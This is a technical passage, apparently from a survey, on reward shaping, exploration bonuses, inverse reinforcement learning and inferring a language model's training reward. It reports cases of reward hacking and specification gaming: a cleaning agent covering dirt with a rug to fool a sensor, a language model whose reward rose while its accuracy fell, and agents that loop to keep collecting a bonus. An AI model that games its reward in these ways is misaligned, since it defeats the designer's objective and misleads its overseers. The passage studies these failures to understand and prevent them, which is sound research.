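With b = 0.1, the agent behaves as it would without the bonus, but the critic ranks cell 2 above cell 3 because an agent in cell 3 has already collected the bonus that an agent in cell 2 is about to collect. An observer who took the critic's output as a list of preferences would conclude that the agent prefers cell 2 to cell 3, even though it moves from cell 2 to cell 3 every time.

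The bonus is harder to correct for than a shift of V by Φ, which an observer who knows Φ can undo by adding it back, whatever the agent's policy is. The bonus's effect on V depends on how often the agent will collect it. With b = 0.1, it adds nothing to the value of cell 4 if the agent is about to leave, but 0.53 if the agent is going to pace between cells 4 and 3. The bonus also changes advantages, which potential-based shaping doesn't. The advantage of moving left in cell 4 is now −0.09 instead of −0.19, so the bonus would also affect a probe trained on advantages.

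With b = 0.2, the agent never leaves. The critic's values are accurate for the training reward, because pacing has a higher return than exiting. They are wrong as evidence of the designer's objective, and correcting the critic won't fix that, because the agent itself now has a different goal. Even so, cell 3, which the agent is rewarded for entering, ties with cell 1 for the lowest value.

As b passes 0.19, the values rise smoothly, but the best behaviour switches from leaving at once to never leaving. To notice the switch, an observer would have to compare the values of the two actions in cell 4 or watch the agent.

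Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing which part of the training reward expresses the task, and designers often don't record this. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Knox's slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, report that 13 of 19 papers used shaping. The researchers examined eight of those 13 closely, and none of them described its shaping reward separately from its task reward or used a recognised method of safe shaping.

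One of the checks compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher return. Rewards for progress can cause this if they add up to more before the crash than the car loses by crashing.

### Exploration bonuses and what the agent knows

A novelty bonus shrinks with repetition, so it depends on what the agent has already seen as well as on where it is. This means it isn't a function of states and actions in the usual sense and the 1999 theorem doesn't cover it, but it can still change the goal. One common bonus rewards the agent for seeing images it failed to predict. Agents with this bonus can get stuck in front of a television that changes channels at random, because the images stay unpredictable however long they watch.

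*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) extends the theorem to such bonuses by enlarging the state. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, the state includes everything the agent has observed so far as well as its current position. The agent starts with beliefs about which environment it might be in and updates them as it observes more. The number of cells it has visited is a property of this larger state, so a designer can use it as a potential Φ. The shaping reward is γΦ(history now) − Φ(history one step ago).

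The same framework explains why the agent gets stuck watching television. Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a BAMDP state into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what the agent's position would be worth if it had learned nothing. The *value of information* is how much more the agent can earn because of what it has learned. Exploring part of a maze has a positive value of information even if the agent finds no reward there, because less of the maze remains to be searched. Watching random channels provides a large amount of information, which is what prediction error measures, but that information has no value because it doesn't help the agent earn anything.

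Lidayan and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping on the enlarged state always preserves the best way of learning, given the agent's initial beliefs, and that no other form of shaping always does. They tested this on a task with two slot-machine arms, one that paid out with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1. In each game, the agent had ten pulls to find and exploit the better arm, and an outer algorithm trained the agent over many games. To discourage switching, the researchers added a reward based on how often the agent had pulled the first arm that paid out. When they used this count as a potential, training was faster and still reached the best strategy. When they used the count itself as a bonus, the agent learned to stick with the first arm that paid out, even if it was the worse one.

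That theorem is about learning strategies. For ordinary reinforcement learning, where the aim is a good final policy, Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker result. If the potential is bounded and never falls during training, the policy that is best for the training reward eventually becomes close to the best for the task. The shaping rewards telescope, so a policy can gain from them only by raising the potential. A bounded potential that never falls must eventually stop rising by any noticeable amount.

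In one experiment, an agent faced 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 each time. When the potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried, it tried more levers than an agent without a bonus and still settled on the right one. With a bonus for varying its recent choices, the agent kept alternating between the right lever and others.

The researchers did not study the critic in this task, but its correct values can be calculated. With their discount factor of 0.9, pulling the right lever forever has a value of 10/0.1 = 100 under the task reward. If the agent has tried all 100 levers, the potential is also 100, so the value under the training reward is 0. An accurate critic's output would therefore not reveal that the agent had found the only lever that gives reward. The correction also changes during training, because the potential rises each time the agent tries a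 new lever.

A harder test was driving a car out of a valley. The agent lost 1 point per time step until the car reached a flag. A bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley helped the car climb higher early on, but the agent eventually learned to avoid the flag to keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential prevented this but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back. The researchers then used a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached during training, which doesn't fall when the car rolls back. With this potential, the agent learned to reach the flag sooner.

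The designer still has to find a suitable potential by hand. Many popular bonuses don't qualify without modification, because they are based on prediction error or the randomness of recent actions, which can fall as well as rise.

### Paying the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, propose a mechanical conversion. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when the algorithm subtracts all of them. Each deduction is larger than the original bonus, to make up for the discounting in between, so the discounted total is exactly zero. If Fₙ is the bonus at step n and the last step is step N − 1, the agent receives on that step:

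−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

This preserves the optimal policies as long as each bonus depends only on what the agent has done so far. Most exploration bonuses meet this condition, but bonuses for "empowerment", meaning how much influence the agent will have over its future states, generally don't.

In the corridor with b = 0.1, an agent that starts in cell 1 collects the bonus on its second move and leaves on its fourth. The deduction on leaving is 0.1/0.81, or about 0.123. The correct values before each move are 0.729, 0.81, 0.789 and 0.877. The conversion therefore preserves the goal but doesn't correct the readout, because cell 2 still ranks above cell 3. The values now also depend on the bonuses the agent has already collected in that episode, and a critic lacks that information if its only input is the current cell.

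With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 becomes a deduction of about 15 after 500 steps. Forbes and colleagues warn that the agent may at first learn from such large deductions that states near the end of an episode are bad. A second version of their method therefore subtracts the average bonus at every step, so that the deduction at the end averages zero. As intended, the delay keeps the agent from quickly discovering that the bonuses are worthless overall, so it pursues them early in training and gives them up later where they conflict with the task. An observer who examined the agent halfway through training might correctly conclude that it was seeking novelty, but be wrong to expect the same of the finished agent.

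*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* generalises the method so that the designer can choose when the algorithm takes back each bonus. Taking it back immediately cancels the bonus, while waiting until the last step gives the original method. The paper proves that every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies fits some such schedule. In two small grid environments, converting the bonuses kept agents from settling on suboptimal policies and sometimes sped up training.

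Lidayan and colleagues object that cancelling the whole bonus at the end of an episode makes little sense when the bonus is meant to reflect the value of information, because what the agent learned is still useful in the next episode. The conversion also requires episodes to end, because an agent that could pace the corridor forever would never receive the deduction.

### Means rewarded as ends

Bonuses for partial progress have a more specific weakness, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse. A designer who pays an agent for reaching a useful intermediate state is treating part of that state's value as if it were reward. They call this conflation and define it as follows, allowing for any change of scale and any added constant:

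proxy reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × optimal value

Here β is a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how much value has been mixed in.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it has a small probability of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is -1. From there it can stay or move on to the final goal, where it receives a large reward and then returns to the common state. The agent tries to maximise its average reward per step.

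Suppose the final goal gives a reward of 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step. The best policy averages about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives 1 in the intermediate state instead of −1, an error equal to 2% of the final reward. Under the proxy, moving on averages 0.99 per step and staying in the intermediate state averages 1. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible in this environment.

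Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if the final reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is low enough. The theorem applies only to the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can only rarely reach the most rewarding states but can stay in, or keep returning to, valuable states with little reward of their own. They also concede that real proxies are unlikely to fit their definition exactly.

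A reward can have this flaw even if nobody added a bonus. Many systems learn a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. People tend to prefer the clip that leaves the agent better placed, but the standard method assumes they judge only what happened within the clip. Marklund and colleagues show that, with unlimited one-step comparisons linking all the states, this mismatch makes the learned reward equal to the value function plus a constant. They cite as an example an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward in 2018 to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

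In the corridor, using the optimal value function as a potential leaves the best policy unchanged. If the designer instead uses the same function to reward the agent directly, giving it the value of each cell it enters, then from cell 4, pacing between cells 3 and 4 is worth about 9.5 and leaving is worth 1, so the agent stays inside.

### Why a wrong reward can produce a better agent

All these results describe agents that fully optimise their training reward. Real agents have limited time, memory and foresight, and some do better at the task when they train on a different reward.

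In the corridor, an agent with γ = 0 maximises only its next reward, so under the task reward it has no reason to prefer either direction in cells 1 to 3. If the designer adds the shaping reward based on the optimal values for γ = 0.9, moves to the right earn 0 and moves to the left earn less, so the agent walks straight out. This added reward isn't potential-based for this agent, because it uses a discount factor of 0.9 and the agent's is 0. Shaping with γ = 0 would add −Φ(current cell) whatever the agent did, so it couldn't help the agent choose a direction. To get this agent to do the task, the designer has to change what the agent optimises.

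Singh, Lewis and Barto made the general argument in 2009, and developed it with Sorg in 2010. They distinguished the designer's measure of an agent's performance from the reward the agent learns from, and looked for the reward that leads to the best score on that measure. According to Lidayan and colleagues' summary of the 2009 paper, the best reward depends on what the agent's likely environments have in common and on the agent's own properties. Marklund and colleagues add that rewards found this way often include instrumental goals, because this speeds up learning. Biologists use similar reasoning to explain why animals seem to want food and play for their own sake, although both contribute only indirectly to reproduction.

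A designer who chooses a reward for this reason makes the training reward differ from their objective on purpose. A readout that correctly recovered the training reward would count as the agent's goals things that the designer wanted only as means.

The advantage may not last when the agent changes. Knox reports that, in a test environment from Singh and co-authors, the reward functions that worked best with one learning set-up could be suboptimal with another. This matters because 92% of 24 surveyed expert practitioners said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Knox recommends first writing a reward that measures only outcomes, then adding shaping as a separate function if necessary. Keeping the two separate would also give an observer a record of what was added.

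### Cases from 2026

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write shaping rewards for small grid tasks, then trained agents with them. The rewards did not have to be potential-based, and success rates rose in one task and fell in another. In the first, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without shaping and in 97.6% after the model had revised its reward using short test runs. In the second, the agent must get past a strip of lava. Agents succeeded in 64.4% of episodes without shaping, 38.2% with the model's first reward and 54.4% with the revised one, with large differences between training runs.

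Some of the failed rewards were based on a misreading of information from the environment. Others flooded the agent with reward for things other than finishing. To detect flooding, the researchers looked for agents with a mean training reward above 0.5 and a success rate below 20%. They treat this as a warning sign, not proof that an agent is exploiting its reward. It is still an easy first check for a changed goal, because it requires a separate measure of success but no access to the network. It is less clear how much the revisions themselves contributed. When Wang and colleagues gave the first attempt the same detailed instructions, the benefit of revising varied with the task and the language model, and none of six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

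Similar problems arise when the agent is a language model. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a model exploits a reward with several components, Verma's remedy is to give the reward only when the answer is correct. The model then can't earn partial credit for wrong answers, although the other components can still affect which correct answer it tends to give. Removing those components isn't always better, as Verma found that training on a single answer score collapsed where training on several components did not.

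Potential-based shaping does not protect against a bad proxy, because it preserves the optimal policies of whatever reward it is added to. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin in a 5-by-5 grid. Its reward came from a sensor that gave the same reading for a clean cell and for one where the agent had put a rug over the dirt. Osei added potential-based shaping that guided the agent to the dirt and, once it was carrying some, to the bin. After training, the agent scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor, used the rug twice and delivered no dirt to the bin.

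Osei then trained a second agent with a penalty for covering dirt or ending the episode with dirt in hand. This agent did not use the rug and delivered two of the four pieces, with the same sensor score of 23. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, since this agent also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch.

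## What behaviour alone can reveal about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward only from an agent's behaviour, so its results can reflect a bonus that changes how the agent acts, but not potential-based shaping. In a single environment, behaviour does not even determine the agent's value function, and the inferred reward depends largely on the algorithm.

### From choices back to rewards

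When a perfect agent moves right in cell 3 of the corridor, an observer learns that moving right is better there, but not by how much. An agent that sometimes makes worse choices reveals more, because it makes slightly worse choices more often than much worse ones. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies one such agent, the maximum causal entropy agent, which maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy, or randomness, of its policy.

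Three equations describe this agent:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

Here s′ is the next state, Σₐ sums over all actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The second equation replaces the highest Q-value with a smoothed maximum, which is slightly higher when several actions are almost equally good. In the third, an action's probability rises exponentially with its advantage.

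An observer who watches for long enough can estimate π by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, and can estimate in the same way how actions change the state. Taking the logarithm of the third equation and substituting the first gives:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer also knows γ and λ, so the only unknown on the right is V. They prove that V is completely free. For any function v over states, the reward

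r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

makes π the agent's best policy and v its value function.

The main step of the proof is to substitute this reward into the smoothed maximum. The reward makes r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equal to λ log π(a | s) + v(s), so the smoothed maximum is v(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. Therefore v satisfies the equations for a value function, and when γ is below 1, it is the only function that does. The third equation then recovers the observed policy.

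Counting leads to the same conclusion. The corridor has four cells with two moves each, so a reward function consists of eight numbers. The policy supplies only four, because the two move probabilities in each cell sum to one. That leaves four numbers undetermined, one for each cell.

If two choices, v and w, give different rewards, those rewards differ by potential-based shaping with the potential w − v. The observed policy therefore determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping.

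### Two rewards for one walk

Suppose the corridor agent has trained on the task reward alone, with λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. The table shows how often it moves right and two of the rewards that explain this behaviour. The exit keeps its value of 0.

| Cell | Probability of moving right | First choice of v | Reward for right, left | Second choice of v | Reward for right, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
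| 1 | 0.775 | 0.747 | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.013, −0.075 |
| 2 | 0.943 | 0.815 | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.003, −0.143 |
| 3 | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.002, −0.169 |
| 4 | 0.977 | 1.001 | 1, 0 | 0 | −0.001, −0.189 |

The first choice of v is the agent's own value function, so it recovers the task reward. With v = 0 everywhere, the reward penalises moving left and gives nothing for leaving. An observer might conclude from the first reward that the agent wants to get out, and from the second that the same agent dislikes the left. Raising the first v by 2 in cell 1 gives a third reward, the one with the misleading potential from the earlier corridor example.

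Behaviour in one environment therefore cannot confirm or refute a critic's state values, because whatever values the critic outputs, some reward in the class is consistent with both those values and the policy.

### Which reward an algorithm returns

If the shaping is potential-based and the agent fits the algorithm's model, inverse reinforcement learning gives the same answer with and without shaping, because the data are the same. The data narrow the answer to a class of rewards that contains both the task reward and the shaped training reward. The algorithm's inductive bias determines which reward in that class it returns, so it won't necessarily return the shaped one.

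Those preferences are often hidden. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, assumes that a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming a constant value function, as if the demonstrator were short-sighted. The method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* instead selects the reward that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most existing methods take an arbitrary member of the class and treat it as the true reward.

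Every class contains a member like the one with v = 0 in the table. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the myopic reward, because an agent given this reward would behave the same way if it looked only one step ahead. They also prove that fitting a policy directly to demonstrations is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning restricted to myopic rewards.

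An algorithm's preference among rewards can mislead anyone looking for signs of shaping. The myopic reward in the corridor is close to the optimal advantages, which are also the shaped reward a designer gets by using the optimal values as a potential. An algorithm that favours myopic rewards would therefore return what looks like a well-shaped training reward, even though this agent had no shaping. One that favours rewards with few non-zero entries would return the task reward, even for an agent trained on the shaped one.

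### What different data leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the reward cannot be detected from each kind of data, even with an unlimited amount of it. Besides potential-based shaping, they define S′-redistribution. When a move can lead to several next states, S′-redistribution raises the reward for some and lowers it for others, keeping the average for the move the same. It also allows any change to the reward for transitions that never happen.

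| What the observer has | Changes of reward that go undetected | Can it detect a potential? |
|---|---|---|
| A Q-function | S′-redistribution | Yes |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy agent | S′-redistribution and potential-based shaping | No |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | No |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with a potential of 0 in all starting states, and changes in places the agent cannot reach | Only in starting states |
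| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and changes in places the agent cannot reach | Only differences between starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Changes to impossible transitions | Yes |

The first row shows that a critic can contain much more information about the reward than behaviour does. Subtracting γE[V(s′)] from Q(s, a) gives the average training reward for taking action a in state s. In the corridor with a potential of −2 in cell 1, the Q-value for moving right from cell 1 is 2.729 and the value of cell 2 is 0.81, so the reward for the move is 2.729 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 2. Someone with an accurate Q-function and knowledge of the environment can therefore calculate the training reward, but can't separate the task reward from the shaping reward using these alone.

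The next two rows differ on whether behaviour can reveal a bonus. An observer of a perfect agent cannot rule out the earlier bonus of 0.1 for entering cell 3, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. But with the bonus, an agent loses less reward by moving left in cell 4, so a Boltzmann-rational agent with λ = 0.05 would move left there about 14% of the time instead of 2%. An observer who knows the task reward could notice this and conclude that the agent had trained on a different reward.

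Noise in people's judgements helps for the same reason. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, people make more mistakes when two trajectories have similar returns, so the error rate shows how large the difference is. Comparisons without errors show only which trajectory is better.

A more sophisticated algorithm cannot get around these limits. Skalse and colleagues show that anything calculated from a data source leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the source does. Real data usually leave it more ambiguous, because they are finite and come from agents that do not follow the model exactly.

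### When the ambiguity does harm

In 2016, Amin and Singh separated two reasons why an observer may be unable to identify a reward. In *representational unidentifiability*, the candidate rewards express the same preferences and lead to the same behaviour in every environment. In *experimental unidentifiability*, the candidates lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but to different behaviour in some other environment, so the observer could distinguish them by testing the agent there.

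For an agent that always picks the best action, doubling every reward is a representational change. Adding a constant to every reward is too, as long as the agent receives the constant at every step whatever it does. The corridor doesn't meet this condition, because the rewards stop when the agent leaves. Adding a large enough constant to the reward for every move would make the agent stay.

Experimental unidentifiability is also harmless if the observer only wants to find good behaviour in the same environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this for each standard model of an agent, but finds no such guarantee when the environment changes.

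Suppose a new door makes moving left in cell 1 lead straight to cell 4. Under the task reward, using the door is worth 0.9 and walking is worth 0.729, so the best policy takes the door. Under the myopic reward, using the door is worth about −0.076 in total and walking about −0.018, so the best policy walks. The two rewards explained the original behaviour equally well, but the myopic reward penalises moving left because of where that move used to lead.

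This is consistent with the theorem on policy invariance, under which potential-based shaping is safe in every environment if the designer computes it from the state the agent actually reaches. Computed that way, with the task values as the potential, the shaping reward for going through the door would be 0.9 × 1.001 − 0.747 = 0.154, and the agent would take the door. The myopic reward in the table depends only on the cell and the move, so it still includes the shaping for the old destination.

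Letting the inferred reward depend on the next state creates a different problem. Nobody has seen the agent move from cell 1 to cell 4, so its behaviour does not constrain the reward for that move. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any average rewards we assign to the moves whose consequences change in a new environment, some reward in the class fits the old behaviour perfectly and has those averages.

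### What narrows the class

Observing a second agent with the same reward can help identify that reward if the agent has a different discount factor or acts in a different environment. In the corridor, suppose the second agent has γ = 0. If both agents have the task reward, the second chooses between its actions with equal probability in cells 1 to 3 and almost always leaves from cell 4. If both have the myopic reward, the second behaves exactly like the first. Its behaviour in cell 2 is therefore enough to distinguish the two rewards.

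In general, the observer writes the formula for the reward once for each agent and subtracts one from the other. The reward cancels, leaving one equation for each state and action, with two unknown values for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to an added constant if the two environments are "value-distinguishing". Environments are value-distinguishing if the two agents' expressions v(s) − γE[v(s′)] can match for every state and action only when at least one of the two value functions is constant.

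Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test a computer can run. The observer puts the coefficients of the equations in a matrix and calculates its rank, the number of independent columns. With n states, the rank must be 2n − 1 for everything but the constant to be determined. If the agents differ only in their discount factors, there is a simpler condition, which the corridor meets. Any function over states whose expected next value never depends on the agent's action must be constant.

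Fairly small differences between environments can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues did this with two agents in a grid of 100 squares, both with a discount factor of 0.9. Moves went to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.4 for one agent and 0.2 for the other. The method also worked when only the discount factor differed. But it is sensitive to mistakes about how the environment works, because a small error can change the rank of a matrix used in the calculation.

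Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot be identified, however many agents are observed, if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agents' actions. In a windy grid with 400 states, observing up to four agents that faced different winds narrowed the class of rewards consistent with their behaviour, but further agents did not help. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it produced the right policy for a wind pattern that none of the four had faced. A recovered reward transfers in this way when observing an agent in the new environment would not have narrowed the class any further.

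A deadline can take the place of a second agent. On the last step, the agent has no future to consider beyond any known final reward, so its choices reflect its immediate reward, much as if γ were 0. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour under a deadline identifies a reward that doesn't change over time, provided that the agent could be in any state just before the deadline and different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently varied visits to the states.

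Observers can also narrow the class of possible rewards by assumption. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, can restrict the reward to a function of the state alone. Cao and colleagues found that the original conditions under which this restriction identifies the reward were not precise enough, and corrected them. Two states count as linked if the agent could reach either one in a single step from the same state. In an environment without randomness, behaviour identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states.

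The corridor also passes this test. If we drop the assumption that the exit gives no reward, the state-only reward that fits the agent's behaviour is 0 in every cell and 0.111 per step outside, forever. Its discounted value at the moment of leaving is 1, so it is the task reward in another form. A chessboard fails this test if every move changes the colour of the agent's square. Adding 1 to the reward on white squares and subtracting 1/γ on black squares would not affect behaviour, because the changes cancel in pairs.

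Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features works similarly. Rolland and colleagues tried this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. They could not identify the reward from two firms' behaviour alone, but it became exactly identifiable once they assumed that it depended only on sales, existing capital and new investment.

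These theorems have a consequence for shaped agents that the experiments did not test. Suppose a designer trains two agents with different discount factors and recalculates the shaping reward for each. Both then behave as if they had only the task reward, so comparing them recovers the task reward without the potential. If the designer instead reuses the first agent's shaping reward for the second, both agents share the shaped reward, and the comparison recovers that. Anyone making the comparison therefore needs to know which method the designer used.

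### If the model of the agent is wrong

So far the observer has had a correct model of how the agent turns rewards into choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* examines what happens when the model is wrong, for three standard models of the agent: optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximising causal entropy. All three tolerate some errors, but even a mild error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

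The corridor suggests why. Suppose the observer believes that γ is 0.89 instead of 0.9, and the algorithm happens to return the reward for a v of 100 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere. This reward gives about 100 for leaving cell 1 and about 10.9 for each bump into its wall. With γ = 0.89, leaving is slightly better than bumping into the wall forever. With the true γ of 0.9, bumping forever gives a discounted total of about 109, so the best policy is never to leave cell 1. The potential cancels only at the discount factor the observer assumed, and since v can be any function, the part that remains at the true discount factor can be arbitrarily large.

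Researchers can usually look up a trained program's discount factor, which is an advantage over studying people, but they are less likely to know whether the program has learned to act well. An observer who assumed that Müller and Kudenko's failed pole-balancing agents were near-optimal would have to infer a reward under which dropping the pole early was good. Inferring an agent's competence and reward together from the same behaviour does not solve this problem in general. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification*, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation always faces degenerate solutions.

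### Decisions that don't need a single reward

An observer can ask whether the remaining candidate rewards disagree about the decision at hand, without trying to identify one reward. Lazzati and Metelli define a loss for each possible decision under each candidate reward and choose the decision whose worst-case loss is smallest. They call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the purpose. It is zero for acting well in the original corridor, since every candidate has the same best policy. It is positive after someone installs the door, because no policy is best for both the task reward and the myopic one. A large value is a reason to collect more data before relying on any inferred reward.

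Lazzati and Metelli show that the safest reward to report is a kind of centre of the candidate rewards. This centre may lie outside the class of candidates, so it may not explain the observed behaviour.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the ambiguity extends beyond small tables of states to tasks with a fixed number of steps and very general states and actions, including continuous ones such as a robot's joint angles. Behaviour in these tasks still determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping and changes in situations that have zero probability of occurring. More data doesn't remove this ambiguity. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, but only for combinations of weights that behaviour can identify.

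Their result also means that an observer who knows both the task reward and a potential-based shaping reward cannot test for shaping by treating the two as features and estimating how much weight the agent gives to each. Every weight on the shaping reward predicts the same behaviour, so its estimated weight depends on the choice of inference algorithm. The test can work for an auxiliary bonus, because the bonus's weight affects how often a noisy agent makes each choice.

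## Inferring what language models were trained to do

Researchers can train a language model on a reward they know, infer a reward from the model's outputs, and compare the two. In three studies that did this, the inferred reward usually ranked outputs much as the training reward did. All three involved an added reward, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but none used potential-based shaping. Under some assumptions, an observer can remove the penalty exactly.

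### Tokens, responses and pairs

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt and the tokens so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The next state is the current state with that token appended. Rewards are usually not discounted, so γ = 1.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score highly on the reward model. Because the reward model scores only complete responses, many studies treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action.

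The demonstrations are responses from the trained model. Researchers usually pair each one with a response from the model before this training, and look for a reward that scores the trained model's responses higher. They can then check whether the inferred reward gives the same scores as the training reward, whether it ranks responses in the same order, or whether a new model trained on it behaves like the original trained model.

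Some studies have no training reward to compare their results with. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fitted weights for hand-chosen aims, such as being informative and being kind, to models' choices of polite remarks. It then tested the weights by using them to predict further choices. The mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights.

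### The drift penalty as an added reward

Let x be the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score and π_ref the starting model. With the penalty, the model trains on:

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, which has two parts, β log π_ref(y | x) and −β log π(y | x). The first is an ordinary added reward that is higher for text the starting model was likely to produce. The second rewards randomness, as in the maximum causal entropy model. The first part depends on which token the model picks, so it is not potential-based, and it changes the best policy.

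Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. The starting model gives "very good" a probability of 0.25, "very bad" 0.25 and "no comment" 0.5. The reward is 1 for "very good" and 0 for the others, and β = 1. Without the penalty, the best policy is always to reply "very good". With it, the best policy is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The policy π* has the highest average training return because the average return of any policy π equals β log Z(x) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and π*. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. In the example, Z is 1.430 and the three probabilities become 0.475, 0.175 and 0.350.

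An observer who looked only at these frequencies would conclude that the model prefers "no comment" to "very bad". The two replies have the same reward, and the difference comes entirely from the starting model. Rearranging the formula removes it:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The log-ratios are 0.643, −0.357 and −0.357. The two unrewarded replies now tie, and "very good" is exactly 1 higher. The log-ratios differ from the rewards only by the constant log Z = 0.357.

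*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turned this formula into a training method. The method substitutes the log-ratio for the reward and trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The term β log Z(x) cancels because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. For the same reason, the choices determine the reward only up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Adding 5 to the reward for every reply to one prompt would not change the predicted choices. Potential-based shaping with a potential of 0 at the end would not change them either, because over a whole response it adds up to minus the potential of the prompt.

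The log-ratio exactly removes the drift penalty only if training has reached the best policy for the penalised reward and the observer uses the same starting model as the penalty did. The observer also needs β to know the reward's scale. The log-ratio doesn't remove other additions to the reward, so if a designer had added a bonus for long answers, it would contain the bonus and the task reward together.

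The level of the log-ratio is also misleading. Rafailov and colleagues show that its average over the starting model's own responses can't be positive. In the example this average is −0.107, although the average reward for the same responses is 0.25. They also trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, starting from one already fine-tuned on the preferred summaries. The log-ratios of preferred and rejected summaries both fell during training, while the gap between them grew. Anyone who treated the log-ratio as the reward would wrongly conclude that the preferred summaries had earned a negative reward.

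### What the log-ratio means for a single token

For single tokens, Rafailov and colleagues derive:

β log[π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the reward plus potential-based shaping, with the optimal value function V as the potential. Here V includes future drift penalties. In the example, V is 0.357 at the prompt, 0.620 after "very", and 0 after "no" and at the end.

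| Token | Starting probability | Trained probability | Log-ratio | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very" | 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.263 | 0 |
| "no" | 0.5 | 0.350 | −0.357 | 0 |
| "good" after "very" | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.380 | 1 |
| "bad" after "very" | 0.5 | 0.269 | −0.620 | 0 |
| "comment" after "no" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The designer did not reward "very" or penalise "bad", although reading the log-ratios as rewards would suggest both. "Very" has a positive log-ratio because it makes "very good" possible, and "bad" has a negative one because it removes that possibility.

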